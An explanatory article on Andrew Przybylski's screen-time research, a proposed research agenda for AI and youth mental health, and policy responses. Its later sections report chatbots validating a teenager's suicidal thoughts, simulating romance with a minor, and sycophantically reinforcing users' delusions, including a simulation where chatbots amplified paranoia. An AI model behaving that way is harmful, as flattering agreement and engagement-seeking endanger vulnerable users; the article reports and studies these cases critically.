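# Andrew Przybylski on AI chatbots, companion apps and mental health

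## Who is Andrew Przybylski, and what does he conclude from screen-time research?

Andrew Przybylski is a psychologist who studies how video games, social media and other digital technology relate to people's motivation, health and well-being. He earned his degrees at the University of Rochester and is now Professor of Human Behaviour and Technology at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute. According to the institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age* page, he has published more than 100 papers, with over 20,000 citations in the past decade. British public funders fund his research, and he advises OpenAI and Google.

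His best-known conclusion is that the time adolescents spend on screens has only a small association with how they feel, probably too small to justify new policy. He reached it mainly with Amy Orben, who wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on the subject, and Matti Vuorre, now at Tilburg University. In 2019 a UK parliamentary committee called his work the best quality evidence available on the question, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Teens and screens* page. In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), he, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues urge researchers not to repeat the faults of screen-time research when they study AI.

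Most screen-time studies rely on self-report, which is what people say about their own use or feelings. A teenager may report three hours a day on a questionnaire when the phone's log shows five. Even with accurate hours, a link between screens and low mood can come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both. For example, a teenager whose parents are divorcing may feel miserable and spend longer on the phone without the phone causing the misery. The best protection against confounders is a randomised trial, in which researchers might randomly assign half of a group of students to give up Instagram for a month while the other half keep using it, then compare their moods.

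In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, so that someone who set out to test social media and depression cannot quietly switch to television and self-esteem when the first test finds no link. Effect size is how large a difference or association is, which is separate from whether a statistical test can detect it. In a survey of 100,000 teenagers, a dip in well-being too small for anyone to notice can still be statistically significant.

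### Three surveys and 600 million analyses

In January 2019 Orben and Przybylski published "The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used two American surveys and one British one, covering 355,358 adolescents, most aged 12 to 18, who took part between 2007 and 2016. Scientific American pointed out that the psychologist Jean Twenge had used one of the American surveys, Monitoring the Future, to claim that smartphones were destroying a generation.

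Researchers who use large surveys must decide which of dozens of questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and whether to adjust for factors such as household income. In *Improving Transparency*, the thesis chapter that reports the study in full, Orben counted more than 600 million defensible combinations of these choices. She and Przybylski then used specification curve analysis, in which researchers run every defensible analysis, or a large sample of them, order the results by size, and examine the whole range, with the median as a summary. Orben also explains that preregistration could not generally solve the problem, because when anyone can download a dataset, researchers cannot convincingly show that they hadn't looked at it first.

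| Survey | Defensible analyses | Median association (β) | Median share of variation in well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | 0.1% |
| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | under 0.1% |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 (20,004 run) | −0.032 | 0.4% |

A β of −0.035 means that a teenager one standard deviation above average in technology use scores 0.035 of a standard deviation lower on well-being. For comparison, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other questions in the surveys. Being bullied had an association with mental health 4.3 times as negative as screen use, and smoking marijuana 2.7 times, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing* (2019). Eating potatoes had an association nearly as negative as screen use, and wearing glasses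 had a more negative one. In the press release, Przybylski summarized screen use as having "at most a tiny association with youth mental health".

The comparison with potatoes made the study famous, but the press release described their association with well-being as a "negative effect", which a correlation can't establish. The "at most 0.4%" figure is the largest of the three medians, and some subsets of the British data gave higher figures: 0.9% for hours on social media, and 0.8% when the adolescents rated their own well-being. When their caregivers rated it, the median β was close to zero.

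Control variables mattered even more. The median β in the British survey was −0.068 without them and −0.005 with them. The controls included closeness to parents and dislike of school. Adjusting for trouble at home removes a false signal if that trouble drives teenagers to their phones, but it removes some of the real harm if phones cause part of the trouble. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which is happening. The study also could not distinguish homework from late-night scrolling, a limit noted in expert reaction that the Science Media Centre gathered on publication.

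### Company records in place of questionnaires

To avoid relying on self-reported playtime, Przybylski's group obtained play records from seven publishers, including Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft, for *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022). Each publisher's records covered one popular game. The researchers surveyed 38,935 adult players up to three times, roughly two weeks apart, about their mood and life satisfaction, and matched the answers to the logged length of every session.

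The researchers tested whether people who played more than usual in one fortnight felt better or worse than usual in the next. Comparing players with their own usual level removes the effect of stable differences between people, such as personality. An extra hour of play a day went with a rise of about 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16. For life satisfaction, the estimate was −0.04 on an 11-point scale, and the range also included zero. They estimated that an average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any change in mood. The reasons for playing seemed to matter more than the hours. People who played because they wanted to felt better afterwards, and there was weaker evidence that those who felt pressured to play felt worse.

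The logs were accurate, but the sample was weaker than its size suggests. The publishers sent out more than five million invitations, and only about 11,000 players answered the last survey. Those who dropped out were younger and less satisfied with life. The estimated effect of play on mood turned positive when Vuorre and colleagues assumed that the missing players had felt worse than expected, and negative when they assumed those players had felt better. They also could not measure confounders that change over time. More free time, for instance, might raise both play and well-being and so hide a real harm. They call their causal conclusions tentative, and they did not preregister the study. The median player was 34 and about three-quarters were men, so the study provides little evidence about 14-year-old girls on Instagram.

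Other studies using company logs had similar results. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, found a small positive link between playtime and well-being in two games. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, followed 703 American adults across 150 Nintendo games and found no link over any period from an hour to a year. Their equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to dismiss, were inconclusive, and they say they lack evidence that there is no link.

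Przybylski has preregistered other studies. In one, published in 2017, he and Netta Weinstein studied more than 120,000 English adolescents and found no link between moderate use of digital technology and well-being, but a possible small negative link for very high use. Orben describes another in *Improving Measurement*. She and Przybylski used time-use diaries, in which people record what they do through the day. They explored two datasets and fixed their hypotheses before testing them on a third. They found little evidence of substantial harm, even from screens before bedtime.

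A small average association is evidence that an extra hour on a screen does not badly hurt the typical teenager, and it makes hours a poor guide to who is in trouble. It is much weaker evidence about small groups of teenagers. If heavy use lowered the well-being of one teenager in ten by 0.3 of a standard deviation and did not affect the other nine, the average for the whole group would fall by only 0.03. If heavy use harmed some teenagers and benefited others, the average might not change at all.

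### Why the alarm keeps returning

If the associations are this small, the scale of public alarm needs another explanation. Researchers close to Przybylski point to a history of media panics, in which public alarm about a new medium runs ahead of the evidence. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 judged more than half of the several hundred children she had studied to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In the 18th century, people had similar fears of addiction to novels.

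Orben describes a cycle of four stages. People begin to worry about a new technology, often because its spread coincides with another troubling change in society. Politicians see an advantage in the worry and ask scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as unlike the last and have no shared theory to build on. They produce results too late to guide policy, and by then public attention has moved to a newer technology. The name comes from Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push the same boulder uphill for ever.

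Przybylski took this view in a 2021 paper with Vuorre and Orben, which cites dime novels and radio dramas as precedents. In a January 2025 Guardian article on "brain rot", the popular term for a decline in brain function from too much technology, he complained more sharply that weak research gets immediate press when it confirms existing fears. According to the summary on the University of Cincinnati's *All in the mind?* (2025) page, the article's overall conclusion was that no definitive research shows technology either improving or impairing brain function.

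The history of these panics explains why people raise alarms so easily, but it doesn't show that any particular alarm is false, because a society that panicked over radio may still be right about something else.

### The dispute with Haidt and Twenge

Twenge, of San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, think the averages hide the harm. With colleagues, they first objected to the 2019 study in a 2020 letter to the same journal, *Underestimating digital media harm*. Orben and Przybylski replied in the journal and set their plots for technology use beside plots for listening to music.

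Twenge, Haidt and colleagues made the fuller challenge in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use is Linked to Poor Mental Health* (2022), which Haidt calls "our strongest response" in *Social Media*, an online list of publications. They used the same three surveys and method, but analysed social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. The median β was about −0.20 for girls and −0.04 for boys. In a simple analysis of two variables, −0.20 corresponds to 4% of the variation, ten times the 2019 headline figure. This result is a serious objection to calling the association "tiny" for everyone, but it is still a correlation, with all the confounding problems of the 2019 study.

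More recently the argument has moved to three studies by Vuorre and Przybylski, which compared well-being with Facebook adoption in 72 countries and with internet access and use around the world. In *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, Sigaud, Rausch, McClean and Haidt argue that the studies are unsuitable for assessing social media's effects on adolescents because "blending" groups and technologies makes any signal of harm disappear. They also object that Meta, Facebook's owner, helped design the Facebook study by choosing the countries and grouping 13-year-olds with 34-year-olds.

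In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reply that they estimated each country separately, disclosed Facebook's choices in the original paper, and made no causal claims. They write that their critics fault them for missing "something we didn't study", presumably teenage girls' social media use. The reply is scathing, but the two sides are closer on the main point than they sound. If the studies never addressed teenage girls' social media use, nobody should cite them as evidence that it is harmless.

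Przybylski is also sceptical of attempts to estimate an effect for each person instead of an average. In *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*, Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) criticise one such programme, including how it arrives at the proportions of people in its headline findings.

Haidt's side has since widened its case. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) set out seven lines of evidence, ranging from teenagers' own accounts and leaked company documents to experiments in which people cut down their use. They stress direct harms such as sextortion and cyberbullying, which a correlation between hours and mood isn't designed to measure. For depression and anxiety, they focus on use of five or more hours a day, which they say is roughly the current average for American teenagers.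 If heavy use is that common, the harm matters more, but it should also be easier to see in averages.

They also ask for a lower standard of proof, the "preponderance of the evidence" that civil courts use, because they think wrongly judging social media safe would do far more harm than wrongly delaying access until 16. Orben and Przybylski had judged the 2019 associations too small to warrant policy change. Much of the quarrel is therefore about how strong evidence must be before governments act, which better statistics will not resolve.

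Research published in 2026 has not settled the debate over social media and adolescent mental health. *The mistake we're making on teens and social media*, an essay in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes a week in January when Haidt and Rausch released new findings of harm and news outlets also covered a study of over 25,000 British adolescents in which time on social media had no impact on later mental health. Australia has banned under-16s from social media, though Nowak (2026) writes in *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* that clear evidence is lacking that the apps harm most adolescents. In November, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) still found only a weak link between time spent and mental health in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*

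A five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, published in *Pediatrics*, offers some support to both sides. Compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, while anxiety showed no such cycle, Dolan (2026) reported in December in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*. Haidt and Twenge would expect the pattern among girls. But the researchers tracked compulsive use, and Przybylski's group has long argued that how and why people use a technology matters more than how many hours they spend on it.

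## How do he and his co-authors say AI and young people should be studied?

In January 2025 Przybylski and five colleagues published a plan for studying AI, based on their criticism of screen-time research, in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. The article is a Personal View, the journal's label for an opinion article, and contains no new data on chatbots. Karen Mansfield, a postdoctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, led the work under Przybylski's supervision. They wrote the first draft with Sakshi Ghai. The other authors are Thomas Hakman, Nick Ballou and Matti Vuorre.

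Mansfield and colleagues wanted to reach researchers before they developed bad habits. The British regulator Ofcom had reported in 2023 that four in five 13- to 17-year-olds and two in five 7- to 12-year-olds were already using generative AI.

### A review of 25 prominent reviews

To show what had gone wrong in research on social media, they searched for reviews on technology and young people's mental health published since January 2020. They sorted the 3,403 results by Altmetric score, a measure of a paper's online attention, and two of them read down from the top until they had 25 suitable reviews. They rejected two prominent ones over concerns about research integrity and replaced them with the next two on the list.

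Twelve of the 25 were systematic reviews, in which a team searches for every study that meets set criteria. Eleven of the 12 teams (92%) assessed the quality of the studies they found, but only four (33%) used those assessments in their main findings. So a team can warn that a study is weak and still count it alongside the strong ones. This matters because in two of the reviews, the effects or the disagreements between studies shrank as study quality rose.

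Choosing reviews by online attention makes sense for a paper about how research misleads the public, since journalists and politicians are most likely to have seen them. But the sample doesn't represent the whole field well. It would leave out a careful review that nobody shared, and dramatic claims attract attention, so the 25 may make the research look worse than it is. The percentages are also based on only 12 reviews, so one more team using its quality ratings would have raised the 33% to 42%.

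### Questions, measures and samples

Mansfield and colleagues find five faults in social media research. The first is that too many researchers ask questions based on "mono-causal technological determinism", the idea that a technology changes children by itself. For example, someone plots teenage depression and smartphone ownership over time, sees both rise, and concludes that phones caused the depression. But low mood can also lead teenagers to use their phones more, and pandemics and social inequality affect both mood and phone use.

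The temptation to treat different technologies as one thing will be greater with AI, because the term covers a homework helper, a video feed, a faked nude of a classmate and a chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers to begin with interviews and observation, to learn how children encounter AI, and to ask questions without assuming harm. Their example is how to help children "adapt optimally to technological innovation" while making them aware of its risks. That question is also slanted, because it takes the technology as given and leaves children to adjust, although Mansfield and colleagues say elsewhere that companies should answer for harmful content.

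Przybylski and his co-authors distrust self-reported screen time as a measure and consider hours of AI use "perhaps even more concerning". Companies are building AI into apps that children already use, so a 13-year-old may not know when AI has chosen a video or written a search result, and may leave that use out of her total. The total also doesn't show whether she used AI for help with algebra or with a break-up. Mansfield and colleagues want records of which AI applications children use, combined with questionnaires that researchers have tested in different communities.

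A recent trial suggests that self-report can capture the main uses of AI but understate others. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen students access to AI for a learning task and compared their reported use with their ChatGPT logs. Having concepts explained was the most common use in both, but students reported drafting and editing text less often than the logs showed. They may have been shy about uses that look like cheating, and teenagers who role-play a romance with a companion app have at least as much reason to be shy.

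The samples are also too narrow. They rarely include adolescents from poorer countries or from minorities in rich ones, though smaller studies suggest that social media can help some of these groups, including LGBTQ+ teenagers. Mansfield and colleagues want researchers in poorer countries to help set the agenda from the start. They admit that this may conflict with their call for stronger causal methods, because the researchers who know these communities best often have the least money for expensive studies.

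### Causal diagrams and the lonely app users

Most social media studies are correlational, and Mansfield and colleagues want randomised trials wherever these are ethical and practical. For instance, researchers could randomly assign participants content filters or digital literacy lessons and check whether they stuck to them. Until large trials are possible, researchers will have to rely on observational studies, and Mansfield and colleagues recommend using causal diagrams for these.

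In a causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, each factor is a point and each arrow means "causes". "Acyclic" means that the arrows never form a loop. So if loneliness leads teenagers to use an app and the app makes them lonelier, researchers draw loneliness in March, app use in April and loneliness in May as three separate points.

Suppose a researcher surveys 1,000 teenagers about a companion app that has no effect, though nobody knows that. Before the app existed, 200 of them were isolated. Of the isolated teenagers, 120 start using the app, as do 80 of the other 800. Whether or not they use it, 60% of the isolated teenagers and 10% of the others are lonely.

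| | Lonely app users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Already isolated | 72 of 120 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Not isolated | 8 of 80 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

Forty percent of users are lonely, compared with 15% of non-users, so a newspaper could truthfully report that users are more than twice as likely to be lonely. The whole gap comes from who chose the app, because 60% of users were already isolated, compared with 10% of non-users. The diagram has arrows from isolation to app use and to loneliness, but none from app use to loneliness. The researcher can see from it that isolation is a confounder and that she should compare users with non-users separately among isolated people and among everyone else. Within each group, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely.

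This only works if the arrows in the causal diagram are correct. If the app had caused some of the isolation, an arrow would run from app use to isolation, and adjusting for isolation would hide some of the app's harm, as with trouble at home in the British survey.

Przybylski's group has tried the method on games. In *How Do Video Games Affect Mental Health?*, Ballou, Hakman and colleagues (2025) discuss and diagram 13 ways games might affect players. They concede that researchers in their field have found it almost impossible to agree on the confounders for any one effect, so critics can say that a study adjusted for too little or too much.

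They also insist that researchers say what they are comparing gaming with. Their example is Bukayo, a teenager who plays sports games on an Xbox. The effect of gaming on his stress is the difference between how stressed he is after playing and how stressed he would have been had he read a book instead. An hour on a companion app might replace sleep, TikTok or time with a friend, and the effect on loneliness could be different in each case.

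Trials need the same care. Ballou and colleagues recount that early experimenters compared a violent game with a non-violent one that might also be slower or less competitive, so they couldn't be sure that violence caused any difference they found. Later researchers mostly compared two versions of one game that differed only in violence. Someone studying companion apps could likewise compare two versions of the same chatbot, only one of which claims to have feelings.

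Some researchers doubt that trials deserve priority. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, including Orben, object that reviewers often favour trials with small or null results over observational studies that point to harm. They treat social media as a complex system, in which one user's behaviour affects others. A student who quits Instagram while all her friends stay on it is left out, so her experience doesn't show what would happen if nobody at her school used it. The same problem would arise with chatbots if they changed how whole groups of friends confide in each other.

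Mansfield and colleagues also criticise p-hacking, which is running analyses until one gives a significant result, and HARKing, which is inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results. Preregistration guards against both, though their accepted manuscript does not list it as a remedy.

### How researchers could get chatbot records

Technology companies hold detailed records of what their users do, and independent scientists almost never see them. Mansfield and colleagues point to exceptions such as the 2022 games study and an experiment with Meta on political polarisation. But they call direct partnerships "slow, privileged, and unstable", and companies tend to exclude under-18s from these partnerships for privacy reasons.

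They highlight data donation as an alternative, in which users obtain their own records from a company and pass them to researchers. European, British, Californian and Japanese privacy laws give people a right to their data, so researchers don't need the company's approval for the study.

Donation already works for adults who use ChatGPT. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people to request and donate their histories, and received 138,000 conversations going back to December 2022. The share of conversations in which users followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, and the rise was most pronounced after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Few people could have reported this change in a questionnaire. Donation can also reach some of the countries that social media researchers neglected. For *Vulnerabilities in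 Personalization* (2026), researchers collected histories from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

The donors are unusual, however. Karnam and colleagues accepted only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. In the donation study described in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their histories. People with the most painful conversations, whom mental health researchers most need to study, may be the least willing to share them.

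Teenagers are harder still to recruit. *YouthSafe* (2025) collected 344 conversations on services including ChatGPT and Character.AI from 15 young people, 11 of them under 18. The teenagers needed their parents' consent, and a teenager who talks to a chatbot about his parents may not want to ask them for it. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that most major online services handled access requests satisfactorily, but the amount of data they supplied varied greatly, so researchers can't count on a small companion app to provide records as full as OpenAI's.

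Mansfield and colleagues list other options, including tracking software on participants' devices, mock platforms built for experiments, and independent researchers embedded in technology companies. An embedded researcher could see how a chatbot works and perhaps test changes to it, but would depend on the company's goodwill. The authors therefore want clear rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. They declare one of their own, because Przybylski and Vuorre were contributing to a project between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research. The center had invited them, and Meta had no say over their contributions.

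In that project, Meta shares Instagram data with outside researchers who study the well-being of teenagers and young adults. An independent board chooses the studies, and reviewers approve each plan before anyone collects data, which is a stronger safeguard than preregistration alone. But according to Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), researchers get records of sessions, views, likes and messages sent, but nothing that users wrote. If a chatbot company shared data on the same terms, researchers would learn when a teenager talked and for how long, but they wouldn't see the words, which are most of what they need to study a chatbot.

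Since the paper appeared, European law has opened another route to data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot included, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The obligations start in January 2027. But the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear how far the rules cover ordinary chat, which is where people confide. The threshold for inclusion is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026), and many companion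 apps may never reach it.

### From findings to policy

The last fault is that scientists and journalists present correlations as causes, and politicians then act on them. Mansfield and colleagues give this as one reason to oppose blanket age and time limits. To address it, they propose shared online resources that researchers keep up to date. One is a store of measures covering types of AI use and likely confounders, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own. Another is a series of "living" systematic reviews, which researchers update as new studies come out, with an explicit ranking of evidence so that a teacher or minister can tell a trial from a survey.

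They also want a scale of harm severity, with sexual exploitation and trafficking at the top and problems such as cyberbullying lower down. This would help with harms too rare to show up in an average. The UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) similarly separates severe harm to individual children, which it treats as urgent, from average effects on all children. But a scale can only rank harms that someone has noticed, and Mansfield and colleagues do not propose a system for collecting reports of such harms.

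### Can research keep pace with the products?

In the press release *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for studying the impact of artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), Przybylski warned that unless researchers learn from the past, "in ten years we could be back to square one", with people feeling as helpless about AI as they do about social media and smartphones. He called for "active steps now" to make AI safe and beneficial for children and adolescents, and for a framework that holds big technology firms accountable. The paper's jointly written ending puts more weight on the danger of another media panic.

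Progress since then has been slow. Meta and the Center for Open Science announced the Instagram project in January 2024, according to the center's *RFP for Instagram Data Access Pilot* (2024), and two and a half years later Meta was still telling researchers how to apply. In December 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a study of how to research the effects of smartphones and social media on children, a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones and Social Media* (2025). Thirteen months later DSIT published the results, which were only a plan for further research. DSIT's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026) makes recommendations similar to those of Mansfield and colleagues, including stronger causal methods and better data on use. By June 2026 ministers were already announcing decisions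 from a consultation that had covered age restrictions on social media and AI chatbots, according to DSIT's *Summary of evidence document* (2026).

The Lancet paper has also dated quickly. It discusses AI therapists and deepfakes but never mentions companion apps by name. Fifteen months later, the Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) reported that 46% of the American boys and 33% of the girls surveyed saw chatbots as a potential friend.

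Parts of the programme can cope with this speed. Researchers who study a feature, such as a chatbot's memory of past conversations, can produce findings that still apply after the product changes. Donated histories go back years, so researchers can examine a change in a chatbot that nobody studied at the time. But they can't go back and ask users how they felt, which is a good reason to follow another of the authors' suggestions and add records of technology use to long-running studies that already survey young people's mental health.

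A bigger problem is that Mansfield and colleagues want interviews and observation first, and large trials only later. Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue in a 2025 report in *Science* that researchers must stop working in sequence, because technology products change daily or weekly and companies use the slow pace of science to resist regulation. According to the University of Cambridge, they propose creating registries where the public can report harms, much as drivers report crashes, and requiring less evidence before starting to test possible fixes. Even less evidence would be required if a company obstructs research.

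A lower threshold would mean testing fixes for some problems that turn out not to exist. But testing a fix can produce the causal evidence that Mansfield and colleagues want. If a company randomly gave half its users a companion that ended long late-night conversations, and a month later those users slept better and felt less lonely than the other half, researchers would have evidence that the long conversations were harmful and that ending them helped.

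## What has he said and done about reported chatbot harms?

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT validated his thoughts of self-harm to keep him engaged and was "functioning exactly as designed", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?*. An earlier lawsuit concerns a 14-year-old from Florida who became attached to a Character.AI persona that simulated a romantic partner, and died by suicide in February 2024. The suit alleges that his mental health declined sharply after he began using the app, according to McLean's essay *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* in Haidt's newsletter After Babel.

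Other reports describe people who developed delusions while talking to a chatbot. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis". In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) mentions a father of three who became convinced he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. During training, people rate a chatbot's answers and tend to prefer those that agree with them, so the chatbot becomes too agreeable. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. He grows more certain and writes more suspiciously. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its replies become more suspicious too. The researchers simulated 300 conversations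 in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the user and another played the chatbot, and paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. No humans took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result is evidence that this loop can happen but not that it is common.

Clinicians have had different experiences. Two of the paper's authors have seen similar patterns in UK clinics, in people with emerging psychosis and mania, though the team cautions that it is hard to infer causes from anecdotes. According to Boles (2026), in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*, John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but it never came. News coverage can't show how common the problem is, because reporters naturally choose the worst cases. Researchers who analysed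 71 articles about 36 mental health crises found that they focused heavily on severe outcomes, particularly suicide, according to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*.

Przybylski has made no known public comment on the Raine case or any other reported chatbot harm. The notes to a February 2026 interview with him, Decoding the Gurus' *Decoding Academia* (2026), mention smartphones and social media but not chatbots.

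### Anecdotes and hasty rules

The closest he has come to a documented position is in the *Lancet* paper he signed with five colleagues seven months before the Raine lawsuit. Mansfield and colleagues warn that concerns "driven by anecdotes in media reports" can lead to reactive policies. They want flexible, targeted regulation instead of blanket laws that set age, feature or time limits.

Their examples come from earlier technologies. From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online gaming platforms between midnight and 6 a.m., and research suggested the law had no effect. China limits under-18s to three hours of video games a week, but one study found no reduction in heavy play. The American Academy of Pediatrics once advised no screens before age two and no more than two hours a day after that. It rewrote the advice in 2016, after a review found too little evidence for specific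 limits. Three years later, the World Health Organization still adopted a rule similar to the old one.

These are good reasons to doubt that time limits work, but they don't show that the limits do damage. To show damage, Mansfield and colleagues point to age checks that threaten privacy and to laws that leave parents responsible for harms that companies should prevent. Their examples also have little bearing on a rule about what a chatbot may write to someone who is suicidal. A teenager who can get round a gaming curfew with a parent's account can't easily get round a change to the chatbot itself.

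### What Britain decided in June 2026

On 15 June 2026 the UK government announced a ban on social media for under-16s and new limits on chatbots. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told MPs that Britain would be the first country to ban chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s. She said it would also restrict the same function on general-purpose chatbots (Hansard, *Social Media Ban for Under-16s*, 2026). She planned a vote on the social media ban by the end of the year and wanted the ban in force in early 2027.

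Kendall relied heavily on public demand. The government's consultation had received more than 116,000 replies, and nine in ten of the parents who replied wanted a ban. People who answer a consultation usually have strong views, but three quarters of parents in a representative survey also wanted a ban. She said she had moved quickly because bereaved families told her that delay could make things worse for children. She conceded that many children would get round the ban, and defended it partly as a way to change what future generations consider normal.

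The social media ban is the sort of blanket age limit that Mansfield and colleagues oppose. The chatbot rule is harder to classify because its age limit applies to only one function, leaving teenagers free to use chatbots for homework or advice. Kendall said that some therapy apps might have benefits and that she would assess the evidence first, which is closer to what the *Lancet* paper recommends.

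A rule about sexualised content would do little about the harm alleged in the Raine case, that a general-purpose chatbot validated thoughts of self-harm. Madeline Reinecke, a researcher in Oxford's psychiatry department, makes a similar criticism in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*. The young people she works with consider chatbot romance an unlikely problem and worry more about relying on AI for emotional support and trusting answers that merely sound expert. She points out that 16-year-olds in Britain can consent to sex but could not have a simulated romance with a chatbot. She would restrict human-like and engagement-maximising features for under-16s, whether or not the chatbot offers romance. Her colleague Holly Bear calls a blanket social media ban "a blunt tool" that goes further than current evidence supports, and wants researchers to build evaluation into the policy from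 the start.

### A harm too rare for a trial

The objection to anecdotes is weaker when a harm is rare and the product is very popular. Suppose ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and causes a psychotic episode in one in every 100,000 of them. That would be 12,000 people, but if researchers ran trials that each gave ChatGPT to 1,000 people, about 99 in every 100 trials would find no cases.

Now suppose that another ten users in 100,000 would have had an episode anyway. That is 120,000 people whom ChatGPT did not make ill, many of them with long and disturbing chat histories. A journalist could report on hundreds of them without finding one of the 12,000. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from ten cases in 100,000 to 11, researchers would need about 16 million people in each half of a trial.

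Given these numbers, a tragic case is not proof that a chatbot caused the harm, and such cases could still occur despite a reassuring trial. Researchers need other kinds of evidence for harms this rare.

Case reports can show how a harm might happen. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people and found signs that user and chatbot both contribute to a delusion, Mills Rodrigo reports. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that gives researchers chat logs, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. If that is roughly right, the laws in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee that ban AI systems designed for mental health treatment will miss most such cases, because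 they don't cover general-purpose chatbots. But people chose to send in their stories, so the collection can't show how common delusions are, and it has no unaffected users for comparison.

Company logs could supply the missing totals, because a company can count how many users express suicidal thoughts and check how the chatbot answered them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. That is a large improvement in the answers as OpenAI judges them, but the figure doesn't measure what happened to the users. If someone stops writing after a bad night, the company can't tell from the log whether they recovered, went to hospital or switched to another chatbot.

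A case-control study could connect the logs to outcomes. Researchers would compare people who have already suffered the harm with similar people who haven't, so they wouldn't have to wait for rare cases to appear in a trial. For example, they might compare 200 ChatGPT users hospitalized with a first psychotic episode with 800 users of the same age and sex who had no such history. If 30% of the patients had held long conversations late at night in the month before they fell ill, compared with 10% of the others, that would be a warning sign. It wouldn't be proof, because early mania can itself keep people awake and talking. The researchers would have to look at conversations from before the first symptoms, and logs are much better for that than a patient's memory.

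A company could even run the enormous trial, since two groups of 16 million would make up less than 3% of 1.2 billion users. It could introduce a safer version to randomly chosen users first and compare the groups, provided it could learn about their health with their consent. No university could do this alone, which is probably the best argument for Przybylski's view that independent scientists need access to technology companies.

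### Acting before the evidence arrives

Haidt and his co-author Zach Rausch don't think protecting children should wait for such studies. In their introduction to McLean's essay, they argue that parents and lawmakers let social media companies experiment on children, and that social media is now so embedded in children's lives that its harms are difficult to undo. Because companion apps are still new, Haidt and Rausch see a chance to act earlier this time. They also distrust companies whose profits depend on keeping users engaged.

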